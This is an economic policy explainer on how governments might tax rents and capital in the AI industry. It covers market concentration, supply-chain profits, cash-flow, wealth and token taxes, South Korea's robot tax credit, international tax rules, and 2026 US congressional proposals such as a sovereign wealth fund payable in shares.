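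Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, find significant economies of this kind, which they think may push the market toward concentration. A leader could also pull further ahead if its models sped up its own research. In its November 2 filing, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. In a later version on November 10, it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

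### What competes the rents away

Four providers with equally good models would struggle to charge $5. Each could win the whole market by slightly undercutting the others, so the price would fall toward $1, the cost of running the model, and no provider would recover the cost of training. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The wiki article *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence* interprets Korinek and Vipra's own evidence as showing a market close to this, and notes that a 17-month-old entrant reached the top. INET's *Neural network effects scaling and market structure in artificial intelligence* counted at least 14 companies competing at the frontier in October 2024.

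Prices were still falling in 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI regained momentum in the third quarter partly through "aggressive price cuts". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, or 3.5 percent of third-quarter sales.

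Open-weight models limit prices too, because their developers publish the weights and anyone with enough chips can run them. Suppose the insurer that pays a provider $20,000 a year for a claims agent could run an open-weight model for $14,000, including the staff to maintain it. The provider could then charge at most $14,000 plus whatever its model's extra accuracy is worth to the insurer. If open models catch up within months, the provider can charge extra for a better model only during those months.

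The insurer would still need chips, though, and cheaper models increase demand for them. Competition among models can therefore move rent to chip makers instead of eliminating it. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

A government can try to reduce rents instead of taxing them. Bastani and Waldenström, in *Future tax challenges in an AI-driven economy*, recommend lower barriers to entry and stronger competition law. A rent tax on the single provider in the example would leave the price at $4, while competition would lower it. But competitors would each pay for training, duplicating the cost, and the government could no longer tax the rent that customers gain through lower prices.

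### Profits along the supply chain

The companies' accounts for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that most of the profit is in chips:

| Business | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| Amazon's cloud business | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39% |
| Google's cloud business | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion | 36% |
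| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| OpenAI (adjusted) | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | −109% |

Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. The cloud figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese survey of the technology companies' results.

One way to judge how much of Nvidia's profit is rent is to ask how much capital would justify it. At the quarter's rate, Nvidia earns $310 billion a year before tax, which would be a normal return on $3.1 trillion if investors required 10 percent. Nvidia spent $9.2 billion in the quarter on operating expenses, including research, and at that rate it would take more than 80 years to spend $3.1 trillion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together have spent a little over $2 trillion on capital in their entire histories, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). Unless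 Nvidia's early investors faced very long odds, most of its profit is rent.

The four companies spent over $210 billion on capital in the third quarter and plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data center equipment to the largest cloud companies in its own quarter. If it earned its average margin on those sales, about $40 billion of that was operating profit, or roughly a fifth of the four companies' third-quarter capital spending.

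A cloud company that buys chips at Nvidia's price may earn only the normal return on them, because the rent has already gone to Nvidia. Korinek and Lockwood therefore treat taxes on the owners of computing power separately from taxes on its producers. A tax on data centers reaches Nvidia only to the extent that it lowers what their owners will pay for chips.

### Why accounting profit is a poor measure of rent

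OpenAI may have rent to tax even though it reports a loss. Accountants count most research and training as an expense in the year the company pays for it, though the benefit may come later. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its stock market debut, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Investors who pay $1.25 trillion and require an 8 percent return expect profits worth the equivalent of about $100 billion a year forever. Any part of the price above the cost of building the company is expected rent.

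An investor who buys AI shares at a price that already includes the expected rent expects only the normal return, because the rent has gone to the earlier owners. If a government then announces a new rent tax, the share price falls and whoever holds the shares that day bears the loss.

Accounts can mislead in other ways. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but Nolan explains that most of it was an accounting charge for the company's convertible notes, which rose in value because investors thought the company was worth more. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares. If scarce researchers capture some of the rent as pay, it appears in the accounts as a cost and is taxed as earnings rather than profit.

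The largest doubt about cloud profits comes from how quickly the hardware becomes obsolete. Suppose a company buys a server for $600 and earns $250 a year from it after paying for power. If accountants spread the cost over six years, they record a profit of $150 a year. The investment returns about 35 percent a year if the server lasts that long, but 12 percent if better chips make it worthless after three years, which may be no more than investors required. The first year's recorded profit is $150 in either case, so it can't be used to tell whether the company is earning rent.

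### A cash-flow tax at 50 percent

A cash-flow tax avoids this problem because companies deduct the cost of a server immediately, so nobody has to guess how long it will last. Suppose investors require a 5 percent return, and each project costs $100 and pays out a year later. At a 50 percent tax rate, the deduction saves the company $50, so its owners put in only the other $50.

| Project pays out | Owners' share | Owners' return | Government's gain in present value |
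|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | −100% | −$50 |
| $105 | $52.50 | 5% | $0 |
| $200 | $100 | 100% | $45 |

In present value, the government gains

t · (X / (1 + r) − I)

where t is the tax rate, X is the payout, r is the required return and I is the investment. For the project that pays $200, it gives up $50 now and collects $100 a year later, which is worth $95.24 today.

A government would find it politically hard to refund half the cost of failures. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together spent $44.7 billion more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, according to 王's figures. If the US government had taxed their worldwide cash flow at 50 percent, with refunds when it was negative, it would have sent them about $22 billion. OpenAI would have received about $5.5 billion if its cash outflow had matched its adjusted loss, and Nvidia would have paid about $39 billion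 if its cash flow had matched its operating profit. Cash flow and accounting profit can differ widely, so these sums only indicate the scale.

### One winner among ten

Governments usually let companies deduct losses from later profits instead of refunding them, which doesn't help a company that fails. Suppose ten AI developers each invest $100. Nine fail completely, and the tenth earns $1,050 a year later. Together they invested $1,000 and received $1,050, so they earned 5 percent and no rent. But anyone who looks only at the winner will see a return of 950 percent.

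| Tax | Investors put in | Investors get back | Return | Government's gain in present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,050 | 5% | $0 |
| 50% cash-flow tax with refunds | $500 | $525 | 5% | $0 |
| 50% of the winner's profit above 5%, no refunds | $1,000 | $577.50 | −42% | $450 |

The tax in the last row would raise money only once, because investors who expected it would not finance the next ten developers. A windfall tax on profits above some threshold would also discourage investment if it did not account for the losses on developers that fail, although Korinek and Lockwood suggest such a tax for profits that a government can identify as rent.

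Investing in AI is risky. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup such commitments. If the company reaches that revenue, part of its profits will compensate investors for the risk that it would fail to. Nobody can observe the size of that risk afterward, so estimates of rent based only on successful companies tend to be too high. The calculation for Nvidia has the same weakness.

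### Investors who earn different returns

Some people persistently earn higher returns on their savings than others, and Bastani and Waldenström think AI could widen the differences. Piketty and colleagues point out that a wealth tax, compared with a tax on returns, favors people who earn high returns, and that this effect compounds over time. Suppose two business owners each start with $10 million and reinvest everything, and one earns 20 percent a year while the other earns 4 percent. A 30 percent tax on their returns raises $720,000 in the first year, and so does a 3.6 percent tax on their starting wealth. The owner with the higher return pays $600,000 under the first tax and $360,000 under the second.

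| Wealth after 20 years | 30% tax on the return | 3.6% tax on wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who earns 20% | $137 million | $208 million |
| Owner who earns 4% | $17 million | $11 million |

Under the wealth tax, more of the capital ends up with the owner who uses it better, so the economy produces more, but her fortune is 19 times his instead of 8 times. Fatih Guvenen and his coauthors studied this trade-off in a model of the US economy in which productive entrepreneurs cannot borrow as much as they could use. They found that replacing the capital income tax with a wealth tax that raises the same revenue increases output and average welfare.

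The efficiency argument for replacing a capital income tax with a wealth tax requires high returns to come from using capital well. But an early employee's shares in a private AI company may earn 50 percent a year because outsiders could not buy them. If a wealth tax shifts the tax burden from that employee to a retired clerk whose savings earn 4 percent, the company produces no more than before.

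Gerritsen, Jacobs, Rusu and Spiritus, by contrast, find that a government should tax capital income if more able people earn higher returns, and also if returns rise with wealth. Suppose a surgeon earns 8 percent on her savings and a clerk earns 5 percent. If the surgeon cuts her hours to earn a clerk's pay and saves the same $1,000, she receives $80 and the clerk $50. A 20 percent tax on the return takes $16 from her and $10 from the clerk, which makes cutting her hours less attractive. A wealth tax would take the same amount from both. This reason for a capital tax does not arise in the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem, which assumes that everyone earns the same return.

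Whether to tax AI fortunes through an income tax or a wealth tax depends on why their returns are high. The case for an income tax is stronger when the returns come from rent or privileged access, and the case for a wealth tax is stronger when they come from skilled people who lack capital.

### One rate for rent and the normal return

Saez and Stantcheva's formula shows roughly how much rent raises the best tax rate for a government that, as in Korinek and Lockwood's model, cannot tell it from the normal return. If a share s of capital income is rent, and the rent does not shrink when the government taxes it, only the remaining 1 − s responds. The best rate becomes

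τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + (1 − s)·e)

where e is again the elasticity of capital supply and g the social value of an extra dollar to owners. The table sets g at 0.52, the value calculated earlier from the ownership of US public stocks.

| Share of capital income that is rent | Best rate if e = 0.5 | Best rate if e = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | 9% |
| 25% | 56% | 11% |
| 50% | 66% | 16% |
| 75% | 79% | 28% |

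If the supply of capital is very elastic, the single tax rate on capital income stays low even when half of that income is rent, and the government leaves most of the rent with its owners. It would collect $16 billion out of $100 billion of capital income. If it could tax rent separately, it could take all $50 billion of rent and 9 percent of the rest, or about $54 billion.

That gain depends on classifying the income correctly. If the supposed rent is really compensation for risk, a 16 percent tax when the best rate is 9 percent would do modest damage, but taking the whole $50 billion would leave nobody willing to finance the next data center.

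## Whether a state can tax AI capital in practice

To tax rent, officials must tell it apart from pay for risk, and to tax automation they must tell software that replaces workers from software that helps them. Most software does both. Suppose two insurers each employ ten clerks and buy the same AI agent, which lets a clerk process twice as many claims. The first insurer has a backlog, so it keeps all ten clerks and processes twice as many claims. The second has no backlog and dismisses five. If the agent uses the same number of tokens per claim, the first insurer uses twice as many tokens as the second and owes twice as much under a token tax, even though it dismissed nobody.

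Chips and robots are no better as measures of lost jobs. The same chips can process claims, forecast the weather or render a film. Statistics on industrial robots count reprogrammable machines that move along at least three axes, so they include welding arms but not AI agents.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider the most direct replacement for the payroll tax lost when AI replaces a clerk, which is a payroll tax on the AI. But an AI agent has no salary to tax. They also warn that defining AI by technical measures, such as a model's size or the computing power used to train it, encourages companies to redesign products to fall just outside the definition. A state could instead tax something companies already record, such as electricity, sales or profits, though these track lost jobs only loosely. It could also tax companies that market their products as AI.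 That would discourage exaggerated marketing, but an insurer that built its own claims agent would owe nothing because it advertises insurance.

### Six ways to write the tax

| Instrument | What the government taxes | Does it reach the normal return? | How firms could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Hours of chip use, or purchases of computing | Yes | Run the chips abroad, or own them if the tax covers only purchases |
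| Token tax | Tokens that a provider sells | Yes, since the provider owes it even without a profit | Run an open-weight model in-house |
| Robot tax | Machines that fit a legal definition | Yes | Redesign the machine, or import the finished product |
| Lower depreciation allowances | New equipment, by delaying the deduction of its cost | Yes, in part | Rent from an owner outside the rule |
| Windfall tax | Profits above a threshold | Only if the threshold is too low | Move profits to an affiliate |
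| Public equity stake | The value of existing companies | Only if investors expect to pay it on new ventures | Stay below the size limit, or finance with debt |

A token tax can be a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would triple the price of a model that sells for 50 cents per million and add 4 percent to one that sells for $25. A percentage avoids this distortion but needs a price to apply to, and a company that runs its own model doesn't buy tokens. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would accept a 10 percent token tax. Suppose an insurer buys a claims agent for $20,000 a year and could run an open-weight model itself for $21,000. A 10 percent tax would raise the provider's price to $22,000. The insurer would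 switch, the government would collect nothing, and the insurer would spend $1,000 more than before.

Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on purchases of computing would encourage large firms to avoid the tax by running their own data centers, as Google and Amazon already do. The government could tax internal use too, but only by the hour, because internal use has no price. Newer chips do more work in an hour, so they would incur less tax for the same work, which would encourage companies to scrap older chips sooner.

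Lowering depreciation allowances requires only a change to the existing corporate income tax. If US companies had to follow the ordinary schedule instead of deducting a server's whole cost at once, they would spread the deduction over six tax years. At a 21 percent tax rate and an 8 percent discount rate, the delay would cost a company about $2.60 per $100 of servers. The tax would be modest and easy to collect, but it would apply equally to servers that replace clerks and servers that store photographs.

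A windfall tax on AI profits requires the government to separate those profits from the rest of a company's income. Faivre and Cen mention making companies put their AI business in a dedicated subsidiary. Suppose that subsidiary sells $10 billion of AI services and rents its chips from its parent. Its profit is $4 billion if the parent charges $6 billion in rent, but $1 billion if the parent charges $9 billion. Tax authorities check such prices against what unrelated companies charge each other, but there may be no comparable sale if the parent designs its own chips and doesn't sell them.

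### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea has come closer to a robot tax than any other country, by cutting a subsidy for automation. Companies there could subtract part of the cost of automated equipment from their tax bills. In 2018 the government lowered this credit from 5 to 3 percent of the cost for medium-sized firms and from 3 to 1 percent for large ones, and left it at 7 percent for small firms. Even the 3 percent credit was worth more to a company than deducting 40 percent of a machine's cost in its first year.

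Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, studied the reform with four coauthors. After the change, robot installations in Korean industries fell 28 percent relative to those in Japanese industries. Investment by affected firms, as a share of their total assets, fell by about 3 percentage points compared with similar firms that kept the credit.

These effects look too large for the credit alone. For a medium-sized firm, the reform raised the cost of a $100,000 robot by 2.1 percent, from $95,000 to $97,000. If that caused a 28 percent fall in installations, each 1 percent increase in cost cut them by 13 percent. A new government was also raising other taxes on large companies and investors at the time, and Braun accepts that this wider change in policy probably affected what firms expected. The comparison with Japan also includes Korea's most profitable companies, whose corporate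 tax rate rose in the same year. The comparison between firms is better evidence because it leaves those companies out, though it measures all investment in fixed assets rather than robots.

The evidence on jobs is weaker. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that affected firms hired more people. In the 2026 version, the average effect is indistinguishable from zero, and employment rose only in firms that could finance themselves easily. Those firms' sales and profits also improved, which suggests that the credit had led them to buy robots of little use. Firms short of cash simply invested less. Braun also cites a study by Kang and colleagues, which found that employment rose by about 3.8 percent in firms with revenues between 50 and 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million), while earnings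 per worker fell.

An opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) opposes robot and token taxes and urges the government to raise the investment credit to 10 percent. It argues that the savings from automation return to the economy as higher wages and profits and lower prices, which create other jobs. Even if this is true for total employment, a clerk who loses a job to automation may still be worse off.

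Even a clear success in Korea would be limited evidence that a real robot tax could work. A company seeking a tax credit has reason to show the tax office that its machine is automated, but under a tax it would argue that the same machine is an ordinary tool.

### One invoice and three tax offices

Suppose a German insurer pays $20,000 a year for an AI agent that runs in a Norwegian data center. The data center's owner makes a profit of $2,000. An Irish company that holds the rights to the model and belongs to a US group makes a profit of $6,000. Under source taxation, a country taxes the income that arises within its borders, so Norway taxes the $2,000 and Ireland the $6,000. Under residence taxation, the country where the owners live or the parent company is based taxes their worldwide income, so the United States can tax both profits. Under destination taxation, the customer's country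 taxes the sale, so Germany taxes some or all of the $20,000.

Source taxes are the easiest kind for a company to escape. A finished data center can't move, but its chips need replacing every few years, and the owner can install the next set elsewhere. The model is even easier to move, because copying its weights costs almost nothing and the owner can transfer them to another company by contract.

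This mobility also weakens the case for taxing rent at its source. A data center that earns 20 percent, 12 points of it rent, is still worth building if a tax takes half the rent and leaves investors with 14 percent. But if the same chips could earn 17 percent in a country without the tax, investors would build there. The first country could take at most 3 of the 12 points before it lost the data center. Those 3 points come from advantages of the location, such as cheap power or nearby customers, while the other 9 come from the model, and the company can earn them in many places.

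A state can tax its residents on the AI capital they own wherever the machines are, but many shareholders are foreigners, pension funds or founders who might emigrate. Owners can also easily postpone taxable income. A founder in the United States owes nothing on the rising value of her shares until she sells them, and if she never sells, her heirs can avoid tax on the gain altogether. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning research group, wants to tax such gains as they build up or when heirs receive the shares.

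Customers are the hardest to move, and Europe already charges value-added tax where the customer is. When the insurer buys from a foreign provider, the insurer itself reports the purchase to the German tax office. Most businesses can reclaim the tax they pay on purchases, but insurers cannot, because insurance is exempt from value-added tax in the European Union. At Germany's rate of 19 percent, the insurer owes $3,800 on the agent and no value-added tax on its clerks' salaries. Germany therefore already has an automation tax on insurers, although nobody designed it as one. The tax distorts how firms produce, which violates the principle of production efficiency, but it applies wherever the data center is.

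### What the global minimum tax covers

Countries can limit competition for profits by agreeing on a minimum tax rate. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent on their profits in each country. If a group pays less in one country, that country can collect the difference. If it does not, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, the other countries where the group operates can.

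The minimum tax exempts a return on physical assets and payroll. In 2026 the exempt amount is 7.4 percent of the book value of buildings and equipment, and it falls to 5 percent by 2033. A group that earns $2 billion in a country without a corporate tax, and has no buildings, equipment or employees there, owes $300 million. If it keeps $10 billion of servers there, $740 million of the profit is exempt and it owes $189 million. The minimum tax on physical capital is therefore close to a rent tax, since a data center that earns only the normal return owes little or nothing. It also rewards a company for putting its servers in the low-tax country where it reports its model's profits.

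The largest AI companies are mostly American, and the minimum tax only partly applies to them. A January 2026 agreement exempts groups with a US parent from paying the difference between their tax and the minimum to their home country or a third country, but they still owe it to a host country that collects it. The United States taxes its companies' foreign profits at 12.6 percent, minus a credit for most foreign taxes. It combines profits and taxes from all countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset low taxes elsewhere.

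The minimum also applies only to taxes on profit, so a country can't use it to stop a neighbor from waiving property or sales taxes, the taxes governments most often waive to attract data centers.

### Subsidies that pull the other way

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists some of the tax breaks that help finance the AI boom, including state sales tax exemptions, local property tax reductions and the federal deduction for new equipment. Ramzanali argues that AI has almost certainly cost the US public more than it has contributed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Part of that is only deferred tax, but a company that buys more servers every year keeps postponing payment.

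A state tax exemption can outweigh a new federal tax. Representative Andrea Salinas, a Democrat, has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers of more than 1 megawatt, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. A 1-gigawatt data center running nonstop would pay $87.6 million a year. If it holds $30 billion of servers in a state that waives a 6 percent sales tax, the waiver is worth $1.8 billion, or about twenty years of the federal tax. The owner would get the waiver again when replacing the servers.

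Some states have begun to reverse course. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, and that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit or attach conditions to their incentives. But the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, adopted one in July 2025 that would bar states from tax policies that unfairly disadvantage AI, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025).

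Ending subsidies has support on both sides. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warns that blocking data centers would send them overseas, but Leddy quotes him calling for an end to all the subsidies. He also told readers that companies would build data centers in the United States without subsidies. If he is right, a tax no larger than today's subsidies would probably not drive many data centers away either.

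The Tax Foundation, which generally favors lower and simpler taxes, argues that denying data centers the full immediate deduction for equipment would push investment abroad, because the change would not affect foreign data centers. But US law already denies the immediate deduction for equipment that companies use mainly abroad, so ending it for data centers at home would remove an advantage that American sites have under the US corporate tax. The Tax Foundation's other objection is harder to answer. If firms can immediately deduct the cost of all other equipment, denying that deduction to data centers taxes one kind of capital more heavily than the rest only because it is easy to identify.

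### Bills before Congress

In the United States, a tax bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills need 60 votes in practice. Faivre and Cen list this as one advantage of taxing AI over regulating it. The sponsors of the main bills are Democrats or, like Senator Bernie Sanders, caucus with them, and Democrats are in the minority in both chambers of the current Congress.

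| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, S. 4825 (Sanders) | Take half of the shares of large AI companies | Referred to the Senate Finance Committee on June 18, 2026 |
| S. 5054 (Warner) | End the immediate deduction for data centers' equipment | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Draft proposal (Wyden) | End that deduction and other tax breaks, and tax the gross receipts of data center operators | Published on August 6, 2026, with a fuller draft planned for the fall |
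| AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044 (Casar) | Tax tokens or AI sales and spend the money on jobs | Introduced on August 6, 2026, and referred to two House committees |
| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, H.R. 10102 (Salinas) | Tax data centers' electricity | Introduced in August 2026 |

None of these has become law. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

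The AI Tax and Work Protection Act (2026) proposes the most detailed token tax so far. Each year, a company that develops or sells access to a large model would pay either 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of its AI sales, whichever is higher. The first amount is higher when a company gives away or uses so many of its own tokens that its sales fall below two thirds of the tokens' market value, so it closes part of the loophole for internal use. A company that deploys an open-weight model would pay the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, according to Casar's press release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). To collect the tax, officials would have to establish why an insurer, for example, installed the model, and few insurers would volunteer that they wanted to replace clerks.

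At these rates, the tax would barely offset the tax break that companies get when they automate a job, though the press release also presents it as helping to do so. A 3 percent tax on the insurer's $20,000 agent is $600, while the payroll tax on a $60,000 clerk is $9,180. The tax would also raise little money. If it had covered all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales in the third quarter of 2026, it would have raised about $800 million, or $3.2 billion a year, compared with the more than $5 trillion that the federal government collects annually.

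Both rates would rise with unemployment. According to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the starting rates would apply as long as unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, is no higher than 5 percent. Like Choi and Connell's wage-linked rule, this would let the tax respond to events that nobody can forecast. But unemployment rises in every recession, whatever the cause, so AI companies' customers could face a tax increase during a banking crisis. The Treasury could suspend the tax only in an extraordinary national emergency.

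In Britain, a think tank has also raised the idea of a token tax to fill gaps in the budget (McElroy 2026, *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump*).

### Critics and supporters

The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that taxing the computing power behind AI could slow innovation, reduce productivity gains and make the United States less competitive. Michel, also of the Cato Institute, opposes AI taxes partly because he disputes that the tax code favors machines. Supporters can fairly answer that a 3 percent tax would hardly slow adoption, because it is small next to the $40,000 that the insurer saves on each clerk. But a tax that small would also protect very few jobs, and a rate high enough to keep clerks employed would be fully open to the critics' objection.

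Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are choosing a tax before saying what it should achieve. They think a special AI tax would slow adoption without raising enough to reduce the national debt much, and would rather reform the taxation of capital as a whole. Ramzanali's list of 34 options reflects how many aims lawmakers could have: 10 options fall on data centers, 10 on AI companies and their products, and only 4 on employers that automate. Another 5 are general reforms, such as a wealth tax or a higher corporate tax, and the remaining 5 cover chips and data.

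The Tax Foundation favors taxing the profits from AI rather than the investment behind them. But OpenAI and Anthropic report losses, while investors value each of them at more than $1 trillion. A tax on profits reaches that value only if the companies become profitable, and only in the countries where they report the profits. A tax paid in the companies' own shares reaches that value now, without waiting for profits.

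Law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz proposed a tax on AI companies, payable in shares, in their article "Sharing the Algorithm", which they discussed with Tax Notes. Sanders adopted the idea after reading about it, according to TaxProf Blog's *How to Tax AI*. His bill's rationale is that AI draws its value from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. The tax would apply once to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, including data centers and advanced robotics, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. A public fund would hold the shares and pay out 5 percent of its value each year. As with a wealth tax payable in shares, nobody would have to find cash or value the company first.

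The payments would be smaller than the companies' valuations suggest. Half of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and half of Anthropic at $1.4 trillion would be worth $1.3 trillion, and paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $195. At that rate, paying everyone the $1,000 a month in the title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) would take a fund of about $82 trillion. The bill would also bring in shares of other companies, but not enough to reach that size.

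For today's companies, the tax is a one-time levy on existing wealth. If it also applies to companies that pass the $200 million line later, investors in start-ups would have to plan for it. Suppose they put in $100 and need $108 back a year later. If the company will owe half its shares, it has to be worth $216 for them to get that. Under a cash-flow tax, the government would have paid half of the $100, but under this bill it pays nothing. Companies could also delay crossing the line, or finance themselves with notes that convert into shares after the tax is due.

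Reason's main objection is that the bill creates a new regulator as well as a tax. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* confirms that the fund's commissioners must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Public control over AI companies is part of the purpose for supporters who worry about the power of a few owners. But some of the commissioners' duties conflict. The price cuts of 2026 helped the insurers that buy from OpenAI and Anthropic but held down both companies' revenue, so a fund that owned half of each would pay Americans more if the price war stopped.
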